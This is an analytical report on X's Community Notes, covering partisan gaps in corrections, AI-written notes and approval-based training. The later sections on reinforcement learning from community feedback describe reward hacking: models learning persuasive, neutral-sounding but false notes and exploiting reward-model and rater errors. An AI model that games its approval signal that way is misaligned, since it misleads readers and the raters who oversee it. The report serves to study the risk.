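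X's other defence is that the standard has to be high. Responding to the Center's report, Keith Coleman told Reuters that a high bar keeps notes effective and maintains trust across perspectives (Deccan Herald, 2024). He said thousands of notes on elections and politics had met it in 2024. That number shows that agreement on political subjects is possible, but it doesn't measure recall.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, explains that a simple majority vote would let partisan blocs promote notes they liked and suppress the rest. Under such a vote, if most people rating a post about the Pratt rumour shared its author's suspicions, they could have attached one of the eight notes supporting the rumour. Readers would then have seen a false claim of fraud with an official-looking confirmation beneath it.

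Notes from earlier elections also suggest that a looser rule would let through a lot of partisan argument. For Indicator, Mantzarlis and Alex Mahadevan reviewed notes from election day in 2024 and found that many were banal bickering.

Publishing every note on the Pratt posts would have worked better than either rule in this case, since 51 of the 60 (85%) were accurate. But if every note were published automatically, partisans would have a much stronger reason to flood the platform, and the notes would not stay mostly accurate. The drawback of the present rule is that it treated the 51 corrections and the eight notes defending the rumour the same way, although anyone could have checked them against the county's records.

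## When one party spreads more falsehoods than the other

The Pratt rumour suited only one party. If one party's supporters post more rumours like it than the other's, a fair system of corrections will correct that party more often.

A speed camera works the same way. It applies one rule to every car, so if young men drive faster than other people, it will fine more young men. The fines alone can't show whether the camera is biased unless we also know how fast each group drives. Adjusting the camera to fine equal numbers from both groups would mean ignoring some speeding drivers or fining some who weren't speeding.

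Arguments about political moderation often confuse three kinds of equality. Equal treatment means applying the same test to a claim whoever makes it. Equal approval means that both sides accept a decision to the same degree. Equal outcomes means that both sides receive the same number of corrections. Community Notes requires approval from both sides regardless of the evidence on each side, so it is closer to equal approval than to the other two.

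Suppose supporters of party A post 100 false claims in a month and supporters of party B post 50. A perfect fact-checker would correct all 150, two-thirds of them A's. To equalise the totals, the fact-checker could drop 50 corrections of A, leaving a third of the falsehoods uncorrected, or add 50 corrections to true posts by B, making a quarter of the 200 corrections wrong. Even the perfect fact-checker may not win equal approval from both sides, since A's supporters may resent being corrected more often even though every claim faced the same test.

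### Who shared links to unreliable sites

Conservatives have long complained that social media companies punish them more than they punish liberals. Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues examined this complaint in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to Mosleh's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), a summary from the Oxford Internet Institute, they found 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

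The researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. By these ratings, people who used the Trump hashtag had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites before the election as the other group had.

Because many Republicans would object that the fact-checkers were biased, the researchers also collected ratings from a politically balanced sample of ordinary people, and the fourfold gap remained. *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, puts the sample at 970 people and adds that the Trump group still shared more low-quality links when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. The Republican-only result is the most persuasive in the study, because those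 raters had no partisan reason to mark down sites that other Republicans were sharing. The balanced sample also gave fairly high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail, so it was not hostile to right-leaning outlets in general.

Site ratings are a rough guide to falsehood, though, because a distrusted site can publish a true story, and people may give a site a low rating only because they have never heard of it. Two of the lowest-rated sites were Before It's News and Not Allowed To.

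The researchers didn't know why Twitter had suspended each account, so the study doesn't rule out bias. Rand concludes only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias when behaviour is also unequal, and says the same would hold if liberals had shared more misinformation. The researchers found similar gaps in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which included people from 16 countries. But they warn that people who share news on social media don't represent the average conservative or liberal, and that the pattern may differ at other times. Conservatives may have shared more misinformation because they saw more of it, perhaps from their own leaders.

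### Which party's posts received notes

A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used judgements of individual posts instead of ratings of sites. The judgements came from English-language notes on X from January 2023 to June 2024 that called a post misleading. The study inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts they followed, and used a language model to read their posts when the researchers' two methods disagreed.

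| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | about 131,100 | about 87,200 | 1.5 |
| Share of those notes rated Helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Notes rated Helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

Each note needs approval from both camps, regardless of whose post it corrects. This requirement did not lead to equal numbers of corrections for the two parties. Republicans wrote most of the posts with Helpful notes on every subject the researchers examined, from 64% on the economy to 82% on health.

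Renault and colleagues checked whether Republicans simply posted more. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts containing the word "the", they found more posts by Democrats than by Republicans. The Republican share grew considerably after Elon Musk bought the company, but it remained smaller than the Democratic share.

Renault and colleagues also considered whether Democrats were overrepresented among the people who write and rate notes. Contributors prefer to challenge their opponents, so a mostly Democratic group would propose more notes on Republican posts. A bridging rule should then narrow the gap between the parties, because notes that appeal only to Democrats would not be rated Helpful. Instead the gap widened from 1.5 among proposed notes to 2.3 among Helpful ones, which they take as evidence that the contributors' politics did not cause it.

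This argument is good but leaves some room for doubt. X's formula scores a note by how a rater at viewpoint zero would judge it, and nothing ties zero to the centre of American politics. If zero moves along the scale and every note's score is adjusted to match, the predicted ratings stay the same, so only the penalties in the formula fix where zero sits. In the earlier worked example, a note that one camp rated 1.0 and the other 0.5 passed with a score of 0.45. Moving zero by 0.4 towards the less enthusiastic camp would cut the score to 0.35, and X would withhold the note. A note with the opposite pattern would rise to 0.55. A mostly Democratic pool of raters could therefore shift zero to the left and make it easier to correct Republicans. Notes on Republican posts may also have been better written or better sourced, which would raise their success rate even if the posts were no more misleading.

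Evidence from outside the formula makes these explanations less likely to account for the whole gap. The Republican-only ratings in the Nature study don't depend on where X puts zero. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses about 1.67 million requests on X for fact-checks from two AI chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. But the chatbots' ratings are imperfect, and the two agreed on only 52.6% of the posts they both rated. In a sample of 100 posts, each agreed with human fact-checkers somewhat more than half the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time.

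The number of requests or proposed notes is a much weaker measure of falsehood than the verdicts. In a separate sample, *Fact-check?* (2026) found that Grok judged 51.4% of posts true when it gave a clear true or false answer. By Grok's judgement, people who doubted a post were about as likely to have doubted an accurate one as an inaccurate one. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts in the period that Renault and colleagues studied, and only 13 became Helpful. The number of proposals shows that Biden had many opponents on X, but it is little evidence of how often he was wrong.

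### What the count of published notes hides

Even a count of accurate published notes can mislead, because it leaves out false claims whose corrections were never published. In the hypothetical cases in the following table, parties A and B make varying numbers of false claims. Every false claim attracts one accurate note, true claims attract none, and raters then block some of the notes.

| False claims by A | False claims by B | A's notes blocked | B's notes blocked | Shown on A's posts | Shown on B's posts |
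|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 80% | 80% | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 95% | 80% | 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 60% | 80% | 20 | 10 |

When raters block notes on both parties at the same rate, the published count has the right proportions, although readers see corrections for only 30 of the 150 falsehoods. If raters block 90% of the notes on A and 80% of those on B, the parties look equally honest. If they block 95% of the notes on A and still 80% of those on B, A looks twice as honest as B, even though it made twice as many false claims. In the last row, the parties made equal numbers of false claims, but the published count is the same as in the top row, so someone who saw only the published notes couldn't tell the two cases apart.

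The general relationship is

shown on A ÷ shown on B = (false claims by A ÷ false claims by B) × (share shown for A ÷ share shown for B).

Renault and colleagues found a ratio of 2.3, which is the left-hand side of the equation. If Republicans and Democrats had posted equally many false claims, accurate notes on Republican posts must have appeared 2.3 times as often as accurate notes on Democratic posts. If they appeared half as often, the true ratio would be 4.6. We can't tell from the success rates of 10.41% and 6.78% which case is closer to the truth, because an unknown number of the proposed notes were bad. X displayed none of 51 corrections to the Los Angeles rumour, which is an example of blocking that favours Republicans, but one claim isn't enough to estimate a party's rate.

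An overall figure, such as NewsGuard's share of false midterm posts without a note, also doesn't show whether the parties were treated equally. To find out, researchers could randomly sample posts by each party's supporters, have a balanced panel judge every post, and check which of the false ones had proposed or published notes.

Researchers could do most of this work with X's public data, but not with Meta's. Mantzarlis reports that, according to the Oversight Board, Meta promised to publish data "on par" with X's. Until it does, researchers could count Meta's published notes by party, but could fill in only the last two columns of the table.

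### Each party has its own errors

Any total of falsehoods by party depends on which claims somebody chose to check. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, shows how much this can matter. In a widely cited experiment, Americans judged 24 headlines, balanced between true and false and between the parties, and Hillary Clinton's supporters told true from false better than Donald Trump's. Clemm von Hohenberg kept the same participants but drew 500 random sets of 16 of those headlines, preserving the balance. Democrats were significantly better in only 49.2% of the sets.

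Clemm von Hohenberg then sampled 80 political news items at random, half from a collection of 775,282 Google News articles and half from 710 items that fact-checkers had reviewed. Among the 1,393 Americans who judged them, conservatives were worse at telling true items from false ones, and liberals were more inclined to believe an item because it suited their side, but both differences were modest. All 31 false items came from the fact-checkers' archives, so even this design relied on what fact-checkers had decided to investigate.

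The direction of the gap also depends on the subject. In *Are Republicans and Conservatives More Likely to Believe Conspiracy Theories?*, Enders, Farhart and colleagues examined Americans' belief in 52 conspiracy theories. Republicans were more likely to believe that global warming is a hoax or that Barack Obama's birth certificate was fake. Democrats were more likely to believe that Trump was a Russian asset or that the Koch brothers, wealthy conservative donors, secretly controlled the world. Members of both parties were equally likely to believe many other theories, including ones about the Kennedy assassination and fluoride.

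To make the comparison fairer, Enders and colleagues wrote five accusations, such as plotting with banks to lie about the economy, and varied only the accused party. Supporters of both parties were more willing to believe an accusation when it was made against the other party. This effect was equally strong in both parties in five of ten comparisons and stronger among Democrats in the other five.

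Results also vary by country and period. In 20 other countries, Enders and colleagues found no conspiracy theory that consistently attracted the left or the right. In five of those countries, including Mexico and Turkey, belief that global warming is a hoax was more common on the left. In the United States, Democrats were once more likely to believe that their government was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the gap disappeared as the subject faded from party politics. Gallup's crime polls show a similar change over time, with Republicans the more mistaken party at first and Democrats later.

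The gap between parties can also widen over time. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that the share of Republican politicians' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–18 to 11.3% in 2020–22, while the share among Democrats stayed below 1%.

These findings are compatible with those of Mosleh and Renault because Enders and colleagues asked representative samples what they believed, whereas the studies of X and Twitter counted what active users posted. A few prolific accounts can make one party's posts much less accurate overall even if its voters are no more gullible. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) describes a study of 139 news stories in which people at both ideological extremes were more likely than moderates to believe the false ones.

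A platform's corrections apply to what people post, so the unequal posting is what matters for them. Building the ratio of 2.3 into a system would still be a mistake, as would building in a ratio of 1, because either would be wrong on some subjects and would go out of date. Checking each claim by the same standard requires no assumption about which party errs more.

### Reward models trained on facts

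AI developers face a related difficulty if training a model to be accurate also makes it favour one party. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers, to score true statements higher than false ones. Three of their four datasets covered general facts, scientific facts and questions that invite common misconceptions, and the fourth contained 4,000 simple true and false statements they generated with AI models.

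They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* gives the example of the left-leaning "The government should heavily subsidize health care," paired with a right-leaning statement that private markets are still the best way to make care affordable. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets. Larger models usually leaned further left.

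Fulay and colleagues looked for the cause of the lean in the training data. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they had removed what they found before training. They also trained a very simple model that could learn only from short sequences of words, to see whether the lean came from style. For example, false and right-leaning statements might both use more negatives. Style was a plausible explanation for the AI-written dataset but not for the other three, and they left the cause open.

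The experiment can't show that the truth leans left, because most of its example statements concern what the government should do, and no fact about rivers or museums can establish that it should subsidise health care. The lean also varied by topic. It was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, while on taxes and the death penalty the models trained on facts preferred the right-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues caution that the models may have learned quirks of the datasets rather than truth, and that AI-written test statements can be biased. They also leave open whether training for truth produces more bias than training for something else, so the lean could come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) identifies that source in its title.

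Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, partly because avoiding harm is a progressive priority and partly because honesty means rejecting falsehoods about climate and vaccines that are more common on the far right. The honesty argument holds where the evidence is clear, because a model that gave false claims equal weight would be less accurate. But Hagendorff's examples are all facts that the right resists, and the argument does not extend to policy preferences, such as support for subsidised health care.

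Later research has confirmed that language models tend to lean left, but by less than early tests suggested. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews this work and notes that small changes in a question's format can substantially shift a model's measured position. These studies don't test whether training on facts causes the lean.

Developers can try to make a model treat both sides equally without requiring it to reach the same conclusions about them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses pairs of matching political prompts and rewards a model for answering both with similar tone and helpfulness. The method rewards both qualities because rewarding only an even tone pushed models towards hedging and refusing, while rewarding only helpfulness pushed them to argue uncritically for whatever the prompt requested.

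Matching the answers is harder when the facts favour one prompt. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that violent crime rose in 2025 and another asks for one arguing that it fell. A model that held both essays to the same standard would report in both that the FBI estimated a fall, which would make the essay arguing for a rise much less convincing.

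## AI-written notes and training on community ratings

Reward models can also be trained on people's approval instead of facts. X trained an AI model to write Community Notes using data on which notes raters found helpful. An AI writer built partly on that model now produces about half of the notes that readers see. Volunteers still decide which notes X displays, so the programme shows what happens when AI systems need approval from people with opposing political views.

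### How AI programs propose notes

Developers can connect a program to Community Notes through a software interface. X sends it posts that users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. The program can propose a note on any of these posts. Only people rate the notes, and the rating form labels them as AI-written.

Miller and colleagues describe the entry test, in which X checks the program's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse classifier. A third check uses ClaimOpinion, a model X trained on past ratings to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these checks tests whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 32 went on to publish notes and 19 were still active in June 2026.

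After that, X limits how many notes a program may propose each day based on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated Helpful minus the share rated Not Helpful. The main version of this calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. By the same count, 10.4% of human writers' notes become Helpful and 9.0% become Not Helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI program with that record could propose only five notes a day.

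The limit also gives AI writers a reason to avoid divisive posts, because the formula counts a deadlocked note as a failure whether or not it is correct. Suppose 20 of a program's last 100 rated notes became Helpful and none were rejected, a hit rate of 20%. If the program then proposes 60 accurate notes like those on the Los Angeles ballot rumour, and raters deadlock on all of them, its hit rate falls to 20 in 160, or 12.5%, and its daily limit falls from 500 to 125.

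X runs its own program, the Community Writer, under the same rules. It first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, and it ignores 83% of the posts in the largest feed. For the rest, two versions of Grok search the web and X and write up to three drafts each. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version, and several more models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to accept. Once the note is published, another model monitors its ratings and can delete it after as few as three ratings. In June 2026, the program drafted notes on 76,787 posts from the largest feed. It submitted notes on 8,981 of those posts, and X displayed a note on 946.

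This saves volunteers a lot of time, but the first filter also removes some posts that people had shown to be worth correcting. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note became Helpful. The filter reduced that share to 55.8%, so the program skipped about a quarter of such posts in its feed.

### How much of the programme AI now writes

AI writers grew from a small experiment to the main source of displayed notes in under a year. In the first months, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes displayed each day, according to a count in Columbia Journalism Review. The R Street Institute found 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, and by March AI was writing 12.7% of all proposed notes. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May. DiResta, whose own bot competes with them,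 found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while using only 22% of ratings. Miller and colleagues also report that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. Much of this is new coverage, since 42% of the posts with a displayed note in June had no human-written proposal. Another 30% had no AI proposal.

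They see the 42% as a sign that contributors were satisfied with the AI note. Some contributors may instead have decided that competing with a program was pointless, but R Street found no drop in the number of human notes up to March.

When thousands of people write notes, their mistakes vary, but a dominant AI writer that habitually misreads one type of source may repeat the same mistake under hundreds of posts. R Street warns that a few large operators could introduce a consistent slant, and that the bridging rule protects against this only in part. The rule should block a slant that favours one party, but it would let through one that neither party notices.

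### AI and human notes on the same posts

Comparing AI notes with human notes is difficult because the two groups write about different posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and compared its notes with those people wrote on the same posts. Grok searched for evidence, with instructions to include sources from across the political spectrum, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. In total, these notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

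Li and Bakker used X's viewpoint factor to sort raters into three groups and calculated the average share of each group's ratings that were "Helpful".

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes. The lower of the left and right figures rises from 67.5% to 73.1%, so the AI notes would also score higher under the minimum formula. But the gap between left and right grows from less than one point to more than six, because the figure rises more among left-leaning raters than among right-leaning ones.

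Raters differ in leniency, and some notes attract more ratings than others, so Li and Bakker also fitted a statistical model to the individual ratings, on the same scale from 0 to 1 that X uses. In this model, the advantage of an AI note depends on the rater's viewpoint factor f, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The equation predicts that a rater at the centre, where f is 0, rates AI notes about a tenth of the scale higher than human notes. The advantage is also 0.100 at −0.5 on the left, but it falls to 0.013 at +0.5 on the right, and beyond about +0.55 raters prefer human notes. The AI notes therefore do best with raters near the centre, who affect X's score most.

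The figure of 0.104 probably overstates how much better the AI notes were, since it includes posts where only the AI wrote a note. The estimate fell to 0.066 when the model allowed for differences between posts. Among people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% gave them the same rating, 15.8% preferred the AI note and 13.2% preferred the human one.

Although the AI notes were rated better, X displayed only 13.07% of them, against 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. X doesn't offer a post to AI writers until enough users have flagged it, while people can write a note as soon as they see the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and X's formula holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. The median number of ratings was 51 for human notes and 22 for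 AI notes.

Two further checks support this explanation. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. When Li and Bakker compared only notes that AI and people had written within an hour of each other, X had displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, though this left just 405 notes.

They also recalculated the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged the competing notes. The AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. With only these ratings, 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have qualified for display, which is too close to tell apart.

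R Street's larger comparison shows a much bigger advantage for AI, but the choice of posts may explain much of it. The comparison covers all the notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by AI writers. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. On political subjects, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. However, AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. In Li and Bakker's study, the human notes on the posts that the AI had chosen did about twice as well as R Street's average for human notes.

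R Street also calculates a "verdict success rate", the share of notes rated Helpful among those rated either Helpful or Not Helpful. AI notes score 88.8% on this measure and human notes 68.5%. The measure leaves out notes on which the two camps deadlocked, so a writer whose correct notes are regularly blocked by one party could score 100%. It does show that raters rarely rejected AI notes outright.

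### Whether the AI notes are accurate

None of these studies checked the notes against evidence. R Street's measures and those of Miller and colleagues all depend on ratings. Miller and colleagues cite the *JAMA* study of vaccine notes as evidence that Community Notes are accurate, but that study covered notes from 2023, almost two years before X admitted AI writers.

Li and Bakker come closest to measuring accuracy by examining the reasons raters ticked for their ratings. Raters who gave a note less than full marks could mark it "Incorrect", and they did so about equally often for AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%). Raters were more likely to praise the sources of AI notes (58.2% vs. 51.2%) and less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% vs. 22.3%). The AI notes' higher ratings therefore seem to come from better sourcing and a more neutral tone, and there is no sign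 that raters found them more correct.

The AI notes did cite somewhat better outlets, averaging 3.48 on a factual-reporting scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.21 for human notes. However, the ratings service covered only 58% of the links in the AI notes and 38% of those in the human notes. A note can also misreport a reliable source. *World's First AI Community Note*, by the blogger nathanpmyoung, describes an early AI writer that tended to declare, after seeing only a little research, that an event hadn't happened.

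Raters' most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. R Street found this reason in 50.6% of the "Not Helpful" ratings for AI notes and 42.4% of those for human notes. One AI note correctly stated that a public figure had been at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Such a note would count as accurate in a study that graded only its facts.

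X uses some checks that don't depend on predicting ratings. For example, if a Community Writer note claims that a photograph is old, a model compares screenshots of the post and the source to check that they show the same image. This tests the note's evidence, although X adopted it to remove notes that raters would probably reject.

### Human suggestions for AI drafts

Raters can also help an AI improve a note before X displays it. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let a top contributor ask Grok for a draft. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes Coleman describing this as "continuous learning from community feedback".

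*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of notes that Grok had produced by early May, on 10,600 posts. The final version usually scored higher than the first, though scores often dropped along the way, and notes with more revisions improved more. Some improvement would occur even without better writing, because Grok mostly revises notes with poor ratings, and a note whose first raters were unusually harsh will tend to score better with new ones.

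Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. Among the suggestions it adopted, those that challenged a draft's main claim raised the score by about 0.085, and those from raters with extreme viewpoint factors raised it less than others did. Whether a suggestion included a link or could be verified made no clear difference to the score. The score can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to evidence, though evidence may still have improved accuracy, which De and colleagues didn't measure.

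Only 1.8% of the collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone. A shortage of raters may explain much of this gap. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, about half the number that a note usually needs. X also treats each new version as a separate note, so its ratings start again from zero, and only 40.9% of those who rated the first version returned to rate the second. Collaborative notes may still be useful, since 76.5% of the posts they addressed had no other proposed note.

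### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Collaborative Notes use feedback to improve one note at a time. A more ambitious approach would use ratings to train the model itself, so that its first drafts are closer to what both sides accept. Li, De and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Their team included the X staff who run Community Notes.

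Ordinary training on human feedback often relies on a small group of paid workers who choose between two answers. RLCF would work as follows:

1. Train a reward model on past Community Notes ratings to predict how various kinds of user would rate a note.
2. Have the language model write notes, and use the reward model to predict the ratings that each one would get from each kind of user.
3. Combine the predicted ratings into an expected helpfulness score, i_n, as X's formula does with real ratings.
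4. Use that score as the reward, adjusting the language model so that it writes more notes of the kind that score highly.

This example, with invented drafts and predicted ratings, shows what the reward would favour. The drafts respond to a post saying that violent crime rose across the United States in 2025. As in the earlier example of X's formula, μ is 0.3, the two kinds of rater have viewpoint factors of +1 and −1, and there are no penalties, so the reward is the average of the two predicted ratings minus 0.3.

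| Draft note | Predicted rating, left | Predicted rating, right | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a lie. The FBI says violent crime fell 9.3%." | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| "The FBI estimates that violent crime fell 9.3% in 2025. Police figures miss unreported crimes." | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| "Crime rose in some places and fell in others, so there was no clear national trend in 2025." | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

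Training would move the model from the first draft towards the second, which makes the same correction without the insult. This is the intended benefit of RLCF. But the third draft earns the highest reward even though it is wrong. The FBI's estimates show a clear national fall.

Li and colleagues warn about both problems with the third draft. First, models may learn to write persuasive notes that appear neutral but are inaccurate. If approval doesn't match accuracy perfectly, a polished false note may get higher ratings than a clumsy true one. They expect this risk to grow as models improve, because a stronger model can find apparent evidence for almost any claim, which makes errors harder for raters to spot. Second, notes may converge on one bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, because a model that only maximises its predicted score will settle on whatever safe wording scores well.

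The proposed remedy for blandness is a reward bonus for notes that use a new style or approach the research differently, with human notes as examples. To help raters see through persuasive errors, one AI could attack a note by checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence while another defends it, and the rater would judge the argument. AI safety researchers call this approach debate.

The bonus for novelty would not make notes more accurate, since a false note can be original. Debate is aimed more directly at the problem, but it can improve the reward only if it leads the raters who supply the training data to use it and change their ratings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AI assistants for raters could make the same kinds of error as AI writers.

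X has already given one of the two versions of Grok in the Community Writer, called CN Grok, extra training on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful. X also customised a separate Grok model to predict whether raters will find a note helpful, and uses it to reject drafts. Miller and colleagues don't say whether CN Grok's training used predicted ratings from different kinds of user, as RLCF requires, or a simpler signal.

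They also don't report CN Grok's results separately, so the effect of the training is unknown. The Community Writer's notes become Helpful more often than the average note, but this could be due to the choice of posts, the discarded drafts or the other version of Grok. X probably already has the data to find out whether the training increased approval. When both versions produced an acceptable note, the program submitted CN Grok's, and on a random 10% of posts it could also submit the other, so X could compare the ratings of the two notes. Finding out whether the training made the notes more or less accurate would require checking them against evidence.

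### Why training on approval weakens it as a test

The bridging rule, which selects notes that raters on both sides approve of, works partly because human writers weren't trained to satisfy it. They may be biased or careless, but their mistakes usually annoy one side, so the rule rejects those notes. A model trained on ratings learns which mistakes annoy people and can avoid those while still making others. Approval from both sides is then weaker evidence that a note is true, even if the raters are as careful as before.

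In this invented example, a program proposes 1,000 notes before and after training. The two "after" rows show different ways the training might have worked.

| | Accurate notes proposed | Accurate notes displayed | Inaccurate notes displayed | Total displayed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 120 (20%) | 8 (2%) | 128 | 94% |
| After, if it learned to persuade | 600 | 240 (40%) | 64 (16%) | 304 | 79% |
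| After, if it learned to research | 750 | 300 (40%) | 5 (2%) | 305 | 98% |

Before training, an accurate note is ten times as likely as an inaccurate one to win approval from both sides. If the model learns to persuade, that ratio falls to 2.5, and readers see twice as many accurate notes as before but eight times as many inaccurate ones. If it learns to research, the ratio rises to 20. The number of displayed notes would increase by almost the same amount in both cases, so X could not tell from the model's success rate which had happened.

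Training on raters' preferences will push a model towards research to some extent, because raters favor good sources. They also favor neutral wording, which is easier to produce than a correct account of a disputed event. A model tends to learn the easiest way to raise its reward, so the result depends on how often raters can tell a well-researched note from one that only looks well researched.

A language model can exploit errors in the reward model as well as errors by raters. If the reward model wrongly predicts that conservatives like notes with three links, the language model will start adding links. Keeping people as the final judges would soon expose this error, because the notes would get worse ratings than predicted. It would not expose a false belief that both sides share, because notes that repeat the belief would get good ratings.

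Developers have long known of this problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to summarise text using 60,000 human comparisons. People rated the summaries very highly, but the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the original and skip irrelevant openings. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting the raters' rules of thumb.

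The same thing can happen with a much larger crowd. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples to predict which AI answers users would mark with a "love" reaction. The model became biased against safety, and filtering the training data barely reduced the bias. The developers therefore trained the language model on this reward model together with two others, one for helpfulness, based on expert comparisons, and one that penalised harmful answers.

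Another way to combine goals is to multiply their scores. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* does this with balance and helpfulness, so an unhelpful answer gets no reward. RLCF could likewise multiply a note's expected helpfulness score by a score for whether the evidence supports the note. The third draft about crime would then get little or no reward, while the second would keep most of its reward.

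The developer would need a source for the accuracy score. For a claim such as the Los Angeles ballot rumour, a program could check the county's published totals. X already does something similar in Collaborative Notes, where it rejects drafts that an AI scores poorly for accuracy. For claims that no public record settles, the developer would have to choose an expert, a fact-checker or another AI as the judge, and many users would object to the choice. X adopted the bridging rule largely to avoid choosing a judge.

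## Measuring AI answers by approval from both sides

When raters disagree about a note, X can leave the post without one. A chatbot has to respond in some way when a user asks whether abortion should be legal, even if it refuses to answer. Developers therefore need a way to choose between answers on subjects that divide people. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, has proposed picking the answer that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

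### Wikipedia's neutrality policy as a model

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, rejects two simpler goals. One is to build a chatbot that never changes anyone's political views. Such a chatbot would have to hide or argue against good evidence that ought to change people's minds. The other is objectivity. Requiring every sentence to be true doesn't settle which truths belong in an answer, and an answer can mislead using only true statements, for instance by leaving out an important fact or choosing unusual examples.

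Wikipedia offered a more practical model, since its volunteers have to produce a single article on each disputed subject. Its "neutral point of view" policy asks them to describe a dispute without taking sides. Under the policy, an article is fair if the main participants in the dispute, even while disagreeing with one another, could agree that it presents their own views accurately and as fully as the context allows.

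Stray turns this test into a survey. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side and ask whether it fairly includes their view, even if it also includes others. They would then look for the answer with the highest approval rate that both sides reach. On the most bitterly disputed questions, that rate may be low. Stray suggests that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side, because people with strong views tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them. A model trained to predict these judgements could also supply a reward for training, much as in RLCF.

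The survey omits part of Wikipedia's policy. Editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many people believe it, and they state uncontested facts as facts. Wikipedia's article on the Earth therefore doesn't discuss modern flat-Earth belief. Maximum equal approval gives both sides the same weight and doesn't consider whether sources are reliable, so it has no similar rule for overruling a popular mistake.

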